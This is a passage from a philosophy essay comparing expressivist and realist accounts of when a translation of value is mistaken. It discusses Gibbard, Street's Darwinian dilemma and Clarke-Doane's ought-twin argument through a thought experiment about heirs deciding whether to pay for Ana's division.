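"Survival" has a similar role in the father's instructions, since whoever decides what counts as survival decides where the money goes. Plunkett and Sundell distinguish the topic of a dispute from people's reasons for having it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to choose a car. Likewise, Lena and Tomas may be arguing about how to use "survival" because they have to decide what to do for Ana, and they will still have to decide that after they stop using the word.

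Not every verbal disagreement is a negotiation of this kind. As Kocurek points out, two people may think two definitions would serve equally well and happen to pick different ones. If Lena and Tomas were in that position, they could toss a coin to choose one. They might also disagree because Lena is fond of her definition and keeps using it, even though both think Tomas's is better.

A successful negotiation doesn't show that the result is faithful. The heirs might agree to use "survival" in line with M because it makes the accounts simpler, but their agreement would be no evidence that the father cared about the highest continuity. Plunkett and Sundell explain how people can really disagree while meaning different things, but an expressivist still needs Gibbard's theory of meaning, or some fact about what the father meant, to call one of the heirs right about him.

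### Baker's case against Gibbard

Gibbard's main argument that meaning is normative concerns two philosophers, Jerry and Tyler. Jerry thinks a speaker's meaning depends on the speaker's own dispositions, while Tyler thinks it depends on the community's. They can agree on every fact about who says what and still disagree about what a particular speaker means, and their disagreement seems genuine. Moore had noticed that questions about what is good stay open in the same way, so Gibbard concluded that the concept of meaning is normative too.

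Baker, in *Intuitions about Disagreement Do Not Support the Normativity of Meaning*, replies that this openness is common. Two people can know everything about the Pope and still disagree about whether he is a bachelor, although "bachelor" is not a normative word. They may be disagreeing about the rule for using the word, which both can follow competently without being able to state it, just as people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar.

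Baker proposes a harder test, based on R. M. Hare's story of a missionary among cannibals who call it "good" to collect scalps. The missionary and the cannibals apply the word to quite different things, yet they seem to disagree about what is good. Now suppose that a third theorist joins Jerry and Tyler. He knows the same facts as they do about a speaker, Jenny, who never applies "green" to anything red, yet he says that her word "green" means red. Jerry and Tyler would think he was talking about something other than meaning, rather than that he had an extreme view about it.

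The test gives a similar result for translations of value. Suppose a third heir knows that the father paid for Ana's medicine and dreaded losing her, but insists that by "Ana's survival" the father meant her death. Lena and Tomas would not regard this as a rival translation. If the third heir said that Ana's death would be a good thing, they would understand him and be appalled. So claims about fidelity have to fit the father's past use of the word, while claims about what is valuable can depart from it to any degree. This is good evidence that fidelity is not normative in the way that value is.

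Baker's explanation for the difference is that a theory of meaning has to explain why people speak and think as they do, whereas a theory of goodness need not explain anyone's behaviour. This requirement is awkward for an expressivist, because people can plan or wish for almost anything, even for everyone to start speaking in the invented words of Lewis Carroll and Dr. Seuss. Gibbard would have to give a principled reason why plans that count as judgements about meaning must stay close to what people actually say. Baker allows that meaning might be normative in another way. Perhaps a word's meaning is whatever interpretation makes the speaker most rational, since people's rationality helps explain what they say. But Baker thinks Gibbard's expressivism is badly suited to this kind of normativity.

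Gibbard later conceded, in reply to other critics, that he had not said in the book how meanings can explain what people do. He called this the greatest blunder he knew of in the book. He proposed treating such explanations the way he and Blackburn had treated moral ones. "The regime's badness caused the revolution" can mean that the regime was bad in being harsh and its harshness caused the revolution, or that it was bad in being lax and its laxity did, and so on through a perhaps infinite list. "He paid because of what he meant by 'survival'" can be read as a similar list, in which each item names a natural property that his meaning might consist in.

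This lets an expressivist mention meanings in explanations, but it does not fully answer Baker, because it does not show why the third heir's claim isn't even about meaning. On Gibbard's theory, the claim looks like an intelligible but terrible plan. Gibbard said that the concept of meaning has to serve both explanation and guidance. The explanatory requirement would rule out the third heir's claim, but it does not follow from the theory of planning alone.

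Horwich also argues that saying two expressions mean the same, as a translation does, need not be a normative claim just because it implies that people ought to use them in the same way. If Cicero was Tully, then Cicero ought to have done whatever Tully ought to have done, but nobody concludes that "Cicero was Tully" is normative. Both implications follow from the logic of identity.

### Morton's case against Gibbard

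Morton doubts that Gibbard's theory of meaning is still expressivist. On this theory, a person judges what Caesar ought to have done at the Rubicon by planning from Caesar's full point of view, with everything he knew and wanted. Nobody can do that. A person can make a rough plan on Caesar's behalf, which may miss something decisive, or give an opinion about what a perfect planner would decide in his place. That opinion is a belief, which can be true or false. Neither heir can take up the father's whole point of view either. If "A preserves what he valued" is a guess about what a perfect reasoner would accept in his position, it is a factual claim, though a very hard one to check.

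Morton also thinks the theory makes meanings too definite. He imagines giving a bright fourteen-year-old a quick explanation of ordinals, numbers that continue past the first infinite one, ω. Asked whether ω + 7 differs from ω + 12, she says no, because she thinks of ω simply as infinity. Her answer is wrong on the standard understanding, but Morton doubts there is a fact about whether she has the standard concept and has misapplied it. The father, who never thought about division, is in much the same position. A superhuman reasoner might derive A from things he believed about survival, but it would be odd to say he had meant A all along if he could never have followed the derivation.

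Morton suggests a repair in which a judgement of meaning has two parts. The speaker endorses an idealised point of view and states an opinion about what someone who held it would conclude. There may be several such points of view, so one can describe a careful or a fruitful way to continue using a word without giving a single verdict on what it means. On this proposal, "A preserves what he valued" is partly an attitude and partly a belief. Lena and Tomas could check each other's beliefs about what a careful reader of their father would say, but they would also have to agree that they should follow a careful reader.

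### If fidelity is a matter of fact

If the critics are right that fidelity is factual, an expressivist can call some translations mistaken in the same sense as a realist can. On this view, the third heir's reading is false. Lena's is false too if the father's dispositions clearly favoured M, and she can discover this by investigating. Explaining these errors doesn't require a theory of plans or attitudes.

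The facts may also fail to settle the matter. If Horwich's verdict on "mass" applies to "survival", it is indeterminate whether the father's word meant A, M or B, because all three agree on every case he considered. Fidelity would then give no reason to reject B. Parfit's argument that a double success cannot be a failure might still be a reason to reject it, but as an argument about what to care about.

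Even after the heirs find out what the father meant, they still have to decide what to do for Ana. If they establish that he meant M, Lena can accept this and still propose the operation, because she thinks he was wrong to care only about the highest continuity. Tomas may answer that heirs ought to carry out the wishes of the dead, and Lena may reply that Ana's future matters more. Both claims are value judgements, so here the expressivist's theory of error has to explain only what it would be for Tomas or Lena to be mistaken in making theirs.

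## Where the expressivist and realist standards part

Suppose two onlookers, Rosa and Emil, follow the heirs' argument about Ana. Rosa is a realist and Emil is an expressivist, but they have the same values, and both think that A, which adds up the continuity of all Ana's continuers, is the correct translation. The table gives their verdicts on five cases:

| Translation | Rosa | Emil |
|---|---|---|
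| An agent adopts B, which treats division as death, because it falsely believes that continuers live for only a week | mistaken | mistaken |
| An agent adopts M, which counts only the highest continuity, but by its own standards would drop M after meeting a sick continuer | mistaken | mistaken |
| Caligula adopts B, and nothing he would call an improvement could change his mind | mistaken | mistaken |
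| An agent adopts M just as stably, and Rosa and Emil think its outlook is as good as theirs | mistaken | mistaken or indeterminate |
| Rosa and Emil accept A, and nothing they would call an improvement could change their minds | possibly mistaken | disputed |

Where Rosa and Emil agree, their reasons differ. Rosa thinks the translation fails to match V, the ranking of outcomes by their actual value. Emil plans not to act on it, even if he is in the position of the agent that holds it. Neither thinks a translation is mistaken just because it conflicts with the agent's own standards. If Caligula now paid for operations like Ana's out of a squeamishness he hoped to lose, the translation he acts on would conflict with his own standards, but Rosa and Emil would both say he had been right to pay.

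Rosa and Emil can disagree about the reasonable follower of M. Rosa holds that at most one of A and M is correct, so at least one reasonable agent is permanently wrong. Emil can call M mistaken because he rejects it, or he can agree with Gamester that there is no determinate answer. They can also disagree about whether A, which they both accept, might be a fundamental error, one that no improvement they would welcome could reveal. Rosa can suspect that it is. Bex-Priestley thinks Emil cannot coherently suspect this, Beddor thinks he can, and Gamester thinks he can only to the extent that he doubts expressivism.

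### Whether saying the same things leaves any difference

Rosa might explain the difference between them by saying it is a fact that A is correct. Emil can agree if he is a minimalist, someone who extends deflationism from truth to related notions. On this view, "It is a fact that A is correct" is true if and only if A is correct, and A then has the property of being correct. The sentence "A is correct" expresses a belief because it can be true. If Rosa adds that her belief represents A as it really is, Emil can accept a minimalist version of that too.

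Jamie Dreier named this the problem of creeping minimalism in 2004. Minimalism spreads to each notion philosophers might use to distinguish realism from expressivism, until they can no longer say what the expressivist denies. Rosa could insist on a stronger sense of "true", in which true sentences correspond to reality. But many minimalists say they don't understand this sense, so they can't use it to explain their own position.

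Dreier, like Golub, proposed looking at explanations instead. On this proposal, only Rosa will mention A's correctness when she explains what it is to think that A is correct. *The real and the quasi-real* (2018) surveys such explanatory distinctions and others based on inference, and concludes that different distinctions suit different purposes. For someone who has to choose a translation, a distinction matters if it affects which translations they may call mistaken, or what counts as evidence of a mistake.

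The difference between the two standards may affect the evidence. Köhler (2021), in *How to Have Your Quasi-Cake and Quasi-Eat It Too*, separates two projects that are both called quasi-realism. The first is to show that an expressivist can make sense of sentences like "I believe that abortion is sometimes permissible, but I might be mistaken". Köhler calls this conciliatory expressivism and thinks it is the only part of the programme that belongs to metaethics. The second is to show that such sentences are true. He reserves the name "quasi-realism" for this project and says it belongs to ethics. On his account, Emil's theory can explain what Emil means by "A would be correct even if everyone preferred B", but only moral argument can show that Emil is right.

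Köhler used the distinction to answer Terence Cuneo, who held that any metaethical theory must explain certain data, including the fact that people can make moral mistakes. Köhler replied that expressivists have to explain what it means to say that people can make moral mistakes, but can leave it to ethics to establish that they can. The reply seems fair in the case of Caligula, whose mistake Emil can explain by describing what happens to the people Caligula lets die. It helps less with the question of whether A and M have a determinate winner because, as Köhler acknowledges, ethics has done little systematic work on questions that abstract.

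He does sketch one argument, that it would be morally better if some moral questions had determinate answers than if none did, because moral deliberation is so central to people's lives. Rosa would reject this as wishful thinking. It would also be better if Ana were well, but that is no evidence that she is. Emil has more reason to take the argument seriously, since he regards "some moral questions have determinate answers" as a moral claim, and people support moral claims with moral considerations. Even so, a claim can be morally welcome and false. It would be better if nobody ever had to choose between two people's lives, but surgeons sometimes do. Emil therefore needs a further argument that this case is different.

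Bart Streumer imagined a quasi-realist who gives an expressivist reading of everything a realist says, including "Minimalism is false about truths about normativity", and then accepts it all. Streumer concluded that this person would have become a realist, so nobody can believe such a thorough quasi-realism, although it might be true. Lillehammer and Möller (2025) reply in *We Can Believe Quasi-Realism* that reading a sentence as the expression of an attitude does not commit anyone to accepting it. An expressivist reads both "It is possible to be mistaken about whether something is wrong" and its denial this way, and still has to choose between them. If this is right, Emil cannot tell from his theory of meaning alone whether his stable translation may be mistaken.

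Lillehammer and Möller also conclude, more radically, that if an expressivist could take over everything realists say, there would be no coherent distinction between the two views, and neither would be true as philosophers have traditionally understood them. They recommend a form of pragmatism, on which abstract talk of truth and reality has practical uses, such as encouraging people to continue a moral argument when tempted to give up because "there is no right answer". If Lena and Tomas were about to toss a coin over Ana's future, Rosa and Emil could both say "One of you is wrong", and on this view it would be a mistake to ask which of them meant it realistically.

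Realists have also come closer to expressivists. Critics often say that reductive realists must allow that conflicting value judgements can both be true. In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) argues that reductive realists can answer this charge by copying the expressivists' moves, and suggests that the remaining difference between the views is unimportant.

An explanation of how people come to think about value could settle this dispute. If the best explanation had to mention facts about value, as the best explanation of people's thoughts about rivers mentions rivers, Rosa could point to something that Emil's theory leaves out. But if minimalism can deflate even the word "explains", there may be no dispute left to settle.

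### Whether independent values would be out of reach

According to *The despair of normative realism bot*, it is natural to think that non-naturalist realism requires a normative "territory" that people's "map" of value should match. Rosa then has to explain why anyone should expect the map to be accurate, even after long reflection.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argued that realists have no good explanation. She starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Almost everyone thinks they have a reason to do what will help them survive, and creatures that thought the opposite would have run off cliffs and left few descendants. Selection acted directly on simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's urge to protect its young, and these influenced people's considered judgements. If humans had evolved more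 like lions, she suggests, men might feel that circumstances sometimes call for killing another man's children.

A similar example, not Street's, concerns Ana. If people reproduced by dividing, as amoebas do, selection would have favoured those who welcomed division, and A would probably seem obvious to nearly everybody. A would seem just as obvious if V agreed with M.

Street asks the realist how these evolutionary pressures relate to the truth about value. If there is no relation, people are like sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer. They would arrive only by luck. A realist may reply that people can correct their course by reflection. Street answers that people can only test some value judgements against others, and if evolution has distorted most of them, they are using distorted judgements to correct distorted judgements.

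The realist can instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value. Street calls this the tracking account and compares it with the adaptive link account. On the adaptive link account, the judgement that we should help those who have helped us was useful because it made people return favours, much as a reflex makes them pull their hand away from a hot surface. It would have been just as useful if it were false. Street argues that the adaptive link account is the better scientific explanation because it assumes less, is clearer, and better explains why people have these values rather than others.

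Some realists question the comparison with luck. *moral lottery* (2011) points out that no chance process decided which values are the true ones, so Rosa need not start by giving every possible set of values the same odds, or conclude that hers are probably wrong. *Tracking the Moral Truth* grants that selection did not track moral truth, but argues that individual organisms may still have evolved the ability to track it.

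*Darwinian Normative Skepticism* finds problems with the two most popular replies to Street. One is that evolution selected people's dispositions to make value judgements because those dispositions were reliable. The other is that the selected dispositions were in fact reliable, whatever the reason for their success. Even if one of these replies works for the badness of pain, it isn't enough to support A. Rosa's ancestors never divided, so she would also have to show that an ability they acquired in dealing with other questions extends to the value of a second continuer.

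Street later extended the challenge to quasi-realists. As Lenman explains, her 2011 argument depends on their claim to have earned the right to speak of mind-independent truths about value. If Emil can say everything Rosa says about such truths, he seems to face the same question about how evolution could have led him to them. Otherwise, he has failed to preserve ordinary moral thinking as he promised.

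Gibbard (2009), in *Evolving Moral Knowledge*, had already replied to an unpublished version of this argument. He took his main example from his teacher Richard Brandt, who studied the ethics of some Hopi in the 1940s. Young men in the community had played a game in which they buried a chicken up to its neck and tried to pull it out as they rode past. The people Brandt asked said the chicken felt pain just as humans do, but they saw nothing wrong with the game. Gibbard simplified the case and imagined people who hold this view coherently. He believes the chicken's pain is a strong reason against the game, even for those who play it. But he can't show that they are worse judges of this without assuming that he is right.

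Such disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who thinks moral judgement is a way of detecting facts. Suppose a patient knows that two well-qualified doctors regard each other as fools and would give conflicting advice. The patient has no reason to believe whichever one they happen to consult. Similarly, if Gibbard and the Hopi whom Brandt describes are equally reliable at detecting a fact about animal pain, Gibbard may have no more reason to rely on his own judgement than on theirs.

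Gibbard answered with his distinction between vast and tempered realism. A vast realist thinks that facts about value are like any others, apart from their subject matter. Science can explain how evolution enabled people to judge the shapes of everyday objects correctly. A vast realist needs a similar explanation for values, and Gibbard thinks there is none. He is not persuaded by the comparison with mathematics, since people apply elementary arithmetic whenever they collect and count pebbles, and the more speculative branches of mathematics need scrutiny too.

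A tempered realist, who does not treat value judgements as indicators of independent facts, denies that there could be basic facts about value radically beyond people's power to know. Gibbard added that quasi-realists need not imitate even tempered realism in full. The tempered realist still insists that values are as factual as anything else, and so has trouble explaining why the usual tests for detecting facts don't apply to them. An expressivist can explain this easily, because he thinks a person making a value judgement is working out how to live.

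Gibbard still wants to hold his plans to demanding standards. He would not trust an ethical judgement that he would give up after contemplating the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly. He might also worry that he would have judged differently if he had grown up among Brandt's Hopi, but what pain is like counts for much more in his planning than this worry. If no reasoning could bring him and the Hopi to agree, he would stop treating them as fellow inquirers on this one question, a stance he calls "parochial".

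This reply continues a contrast that Gibbard drew in 1990 between modest and grandiose objectivity. Lenman interprets grandiose objectivity as what an expressivist would need to imitate vast realism. Modest objectivity is enough for people to discuss norms and coordinate their lives. It lets Emil say that Ana's death would be bad even if he didn't care about it, without having to show that his judgement would detect the badness of her death the way a thermometer detects heat.

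The distinction can affect what people do. Suppose it costs 1.5 to save Ana by dividing her, and Rosa and Emil meet the reasonable follower of M. Paying has a net value of 0.3 if A is right and −0.6 if M is right. If Rosa is a vast realist and regards the other agent as an equally good detector of V, she might become 50 per cent confident of each translation. The expected value of paying would then be 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.15, so she would refuse. Emil may check whether he has overlooked something about Ana. If he finds nothing, Gibbard's theory allows him to keep relying on his own view of what her two future lives are worth, and to pay.

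A critic may find this too easy on Emil, since the follower of M can rely on M in the same way. Gibbard accepts this, and adds that everyone must rely on their own judgment in the end. A realist can say the same, but a vast realist must still explain why that judgment detects anything.

Street's dilemma also complicates Rosa's advantage over Emil. She can suspect that A is a fundamental error because V is independent of her standards, but that independence also makes it hard for her to explain how she could know V. A tempered realist avoids most of this difficulty but has correspondingly less room to suspect a fundamental error. The dispute about fundamental error is therefore partly between two kinds of realist.

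Rosa could win this argument by identifying an evolved ability that has proved reliable elsewhere and showing that it also reveals facts about value. She could also try to show that, on any subject, people need no independent evidence that their most basic beliefs are reliable. To defeat Emil, Street would have to show that someone who plans how to live must regard their plans as evidence of something beyond the plans themselves.

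### Whether a fact about value would settle what to do

Clarke-Doane argues that even if Rosa overcame all these difficulties and learned that A matches V, she could still wonder what to do. The argument appeared in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), and the 2026 comments apply it to Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025). Clarke-Doane agrees with Williamson that there are mind-independent truths about value, and even calls realism "cheap", but the difficulty is that there are also truths of a rival kind.

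People on Moral Twin Earth guide their actions by another concept, which Clarke-Doane calls ought-twin. Applied to Ana, the argument runs as follows:

1. Rosa knows that she ought to pay 1 to save Ana by dividing her.
2. Rosa also knows that she ought-twin to refuse.
3. Both are facts, and she can't both pay and refuse.
4. Her knowledge of the facts therefore leaves open which to do.

Rosa ought to be guided by what she ought to do, but that doesn't settle whether to follow it, because she also ought-twin to be guided by what she ought-twin to do. A theory of reference can't settle this either. Even if everyone's word "ought" referred to the same property, an omniscient expert on language could tell Rosa only which property that was, and she would still have to decide whether to act on it.

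Clarke-Doane does not discuss ontology change, but a new model could also give an agent two rival concepts. Suppose that, in the agent's old sense of "ought", it ought to protect survival. In the new model it might develop two successors to that concept, one based on total continuity and the other on the highest continuity. The agent could know exactly what each requires and still have to choose which to follow.

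Street discussed communities whose word "good" refers to different properties. According to Clarke-Doane, Williamson replied that both communities may be stating mind-independent truths, and that they might also disagree about whose distinction is more natural, meaning that it corresponds better to real divisions in the world. Clarke-Doane accepts the point about truth but doubts that naturalness can guide action. Eklund imagined two communities with different concepts of "tasty". One community's concept happens to be more natural, perhaps because all the food its members like contains a certain chemical element. This would not show that they have better taste. If naturalness were itself a kind of value, it would have a twin too, and the same question would arise again.

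Denying that the twin properties exist would not help either. Clarke-Doane replies that even if there were only one set of facts about value, people could still ask whether to be guided by them. It also makes no difference whether knowing what one ought to do always brings some motivation to do it, because Rosa may feel moved in both directions and still be asking which way to go.

The most direct realist answer is to deny that there is any gap between concluding what one ought to do and settling what to do. A person who understands "ought" and concludes that she ought to pay has, on this view, settled what to do. Clarke-Doane asks what "settled" means. If it describes a factual relation between her knowledge and her choice, there will also be a settling-twin relation between what she ought-twin to do and the opposite choice. If it means that she has committed herself to paying, then her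 commitment answered the question, as expressivists have maintained.

Rosa can also answer that people always have to decide what to do, whatever facts they know. A doctor who knows that a drug will cure a patient still has to decide to prescribe it, and this is no defect in medicine. Rosa wanted V to provide a standard by which her decision could be right or wrong, and V does this whether or not she follows it. If she refuses to pay because she ought-twin to refuse, she acts wrongly. This seems a good defence of realism as a theory of correctness, but it doesn't show why Rosa should care more about acting wrongly than about acting "wrongly-twin", which is what Clarke-Doane asked.

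Clarke-Doane thinks the only kind of theory that avoids the problem is a non-cognitivist one that identifies "What ought I to do?" with "What shall I do?" and treats the second question as basic. When Emil settles what to do, he forms an intention, and he can't both pay and refuse. But a coin toss could also leave him intending to pay, and he could still wonder whether he had chosen well. On Gibbard's view, he would then be asking what to do in a case like his, so his value judgement would not be separate from his plan. The theory explains how a value judgement can end deliberation, but Emil still has to think about Ana to decide well.

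Clarke-Doane adds that people may not need facts about value to decide. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child will die without help and that they can help. They don't also need to know that helping would be good. If this is right, a surgeon who wants to know whether to divide Ana should find out how her continuers would live, and a report about V would add little.

Rosa would answer Clarke-Doane if she could show that nobody can understand "ought", know what they ought to do and still intelligibly ask what to do. She would have to show this without relying on a commitment someone asking that question might lack. Clarke-Doane's case would be stronger with a detailed, believable description of people who know everything about what they ought to do, guide their lives by ought-twin instead, and show no sign of confusion.

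### What other anti-realists would say

Other anti-realists disagree with both Rosa and Emil, and do so in different places:

| View | What makes a translation correct | Caligula's stable B | A reasonable agent's stable M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error theory | nothing | not correct | not correct |
| Relativism | the standpoint from which someone assesses it | correct relative to his standpoint | correct relative to that agent's standpoint |
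| Street's constructivist | what follows from the agent's own values | correct for him | correct for that agent |

An error theorist can't call A correct either. J. L. Mackie compared belief in moral facts to belief in witchcraft. Gibbard thinks this understates Mackie's point, because people know what it would be for witches to exist, but nobody knows what it would be for a property to have "to-be-doneness" built into it. If an agent adopts B because it is wrong about how long continuers live, an error theorist can still criticise it for that factual mistake. But once the agent has the facts right, an error theorist can't say that it values the wrong thing.

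A relativist can say that A is correct relative to Lena's standpoint and M relative to Tomas's. But Lena and Tomas can both accept both statements, and then, as Lenman says of relativism in general, it is hard to see what they were arguing about. Gibbard also shows that stable disagreement alone does not establish relativism. He imagines a man called Wilberforce, who knows all the evidence for evolution and reasons coherently, but still finds it more plausible that a deceiving spirit made the world, fossils included, six thousand years ago. The age of the Earth does not depend on what Wilberforce finds plausible, though what he is justified in believing may. A relativist has to explain why the value of a second continuer is different from the age of the Earth in this respect.

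On the constructivist view that Street describes, a person has a reason to do something if they would judge that they do in reflective equilibrium, the state they would reach by revising their value judgements until all of them fitted together. The agent that would drop M after meeting a sick continuer is therefore mistaken now, even though there is no V for it to have missed. The view also avoids the Darwinian dilemma, because the values that evolution gave people are part of what makes their judgements true. But if B fits everything else that Caligula values, B is correct for him, and he has no reason to save Ana.
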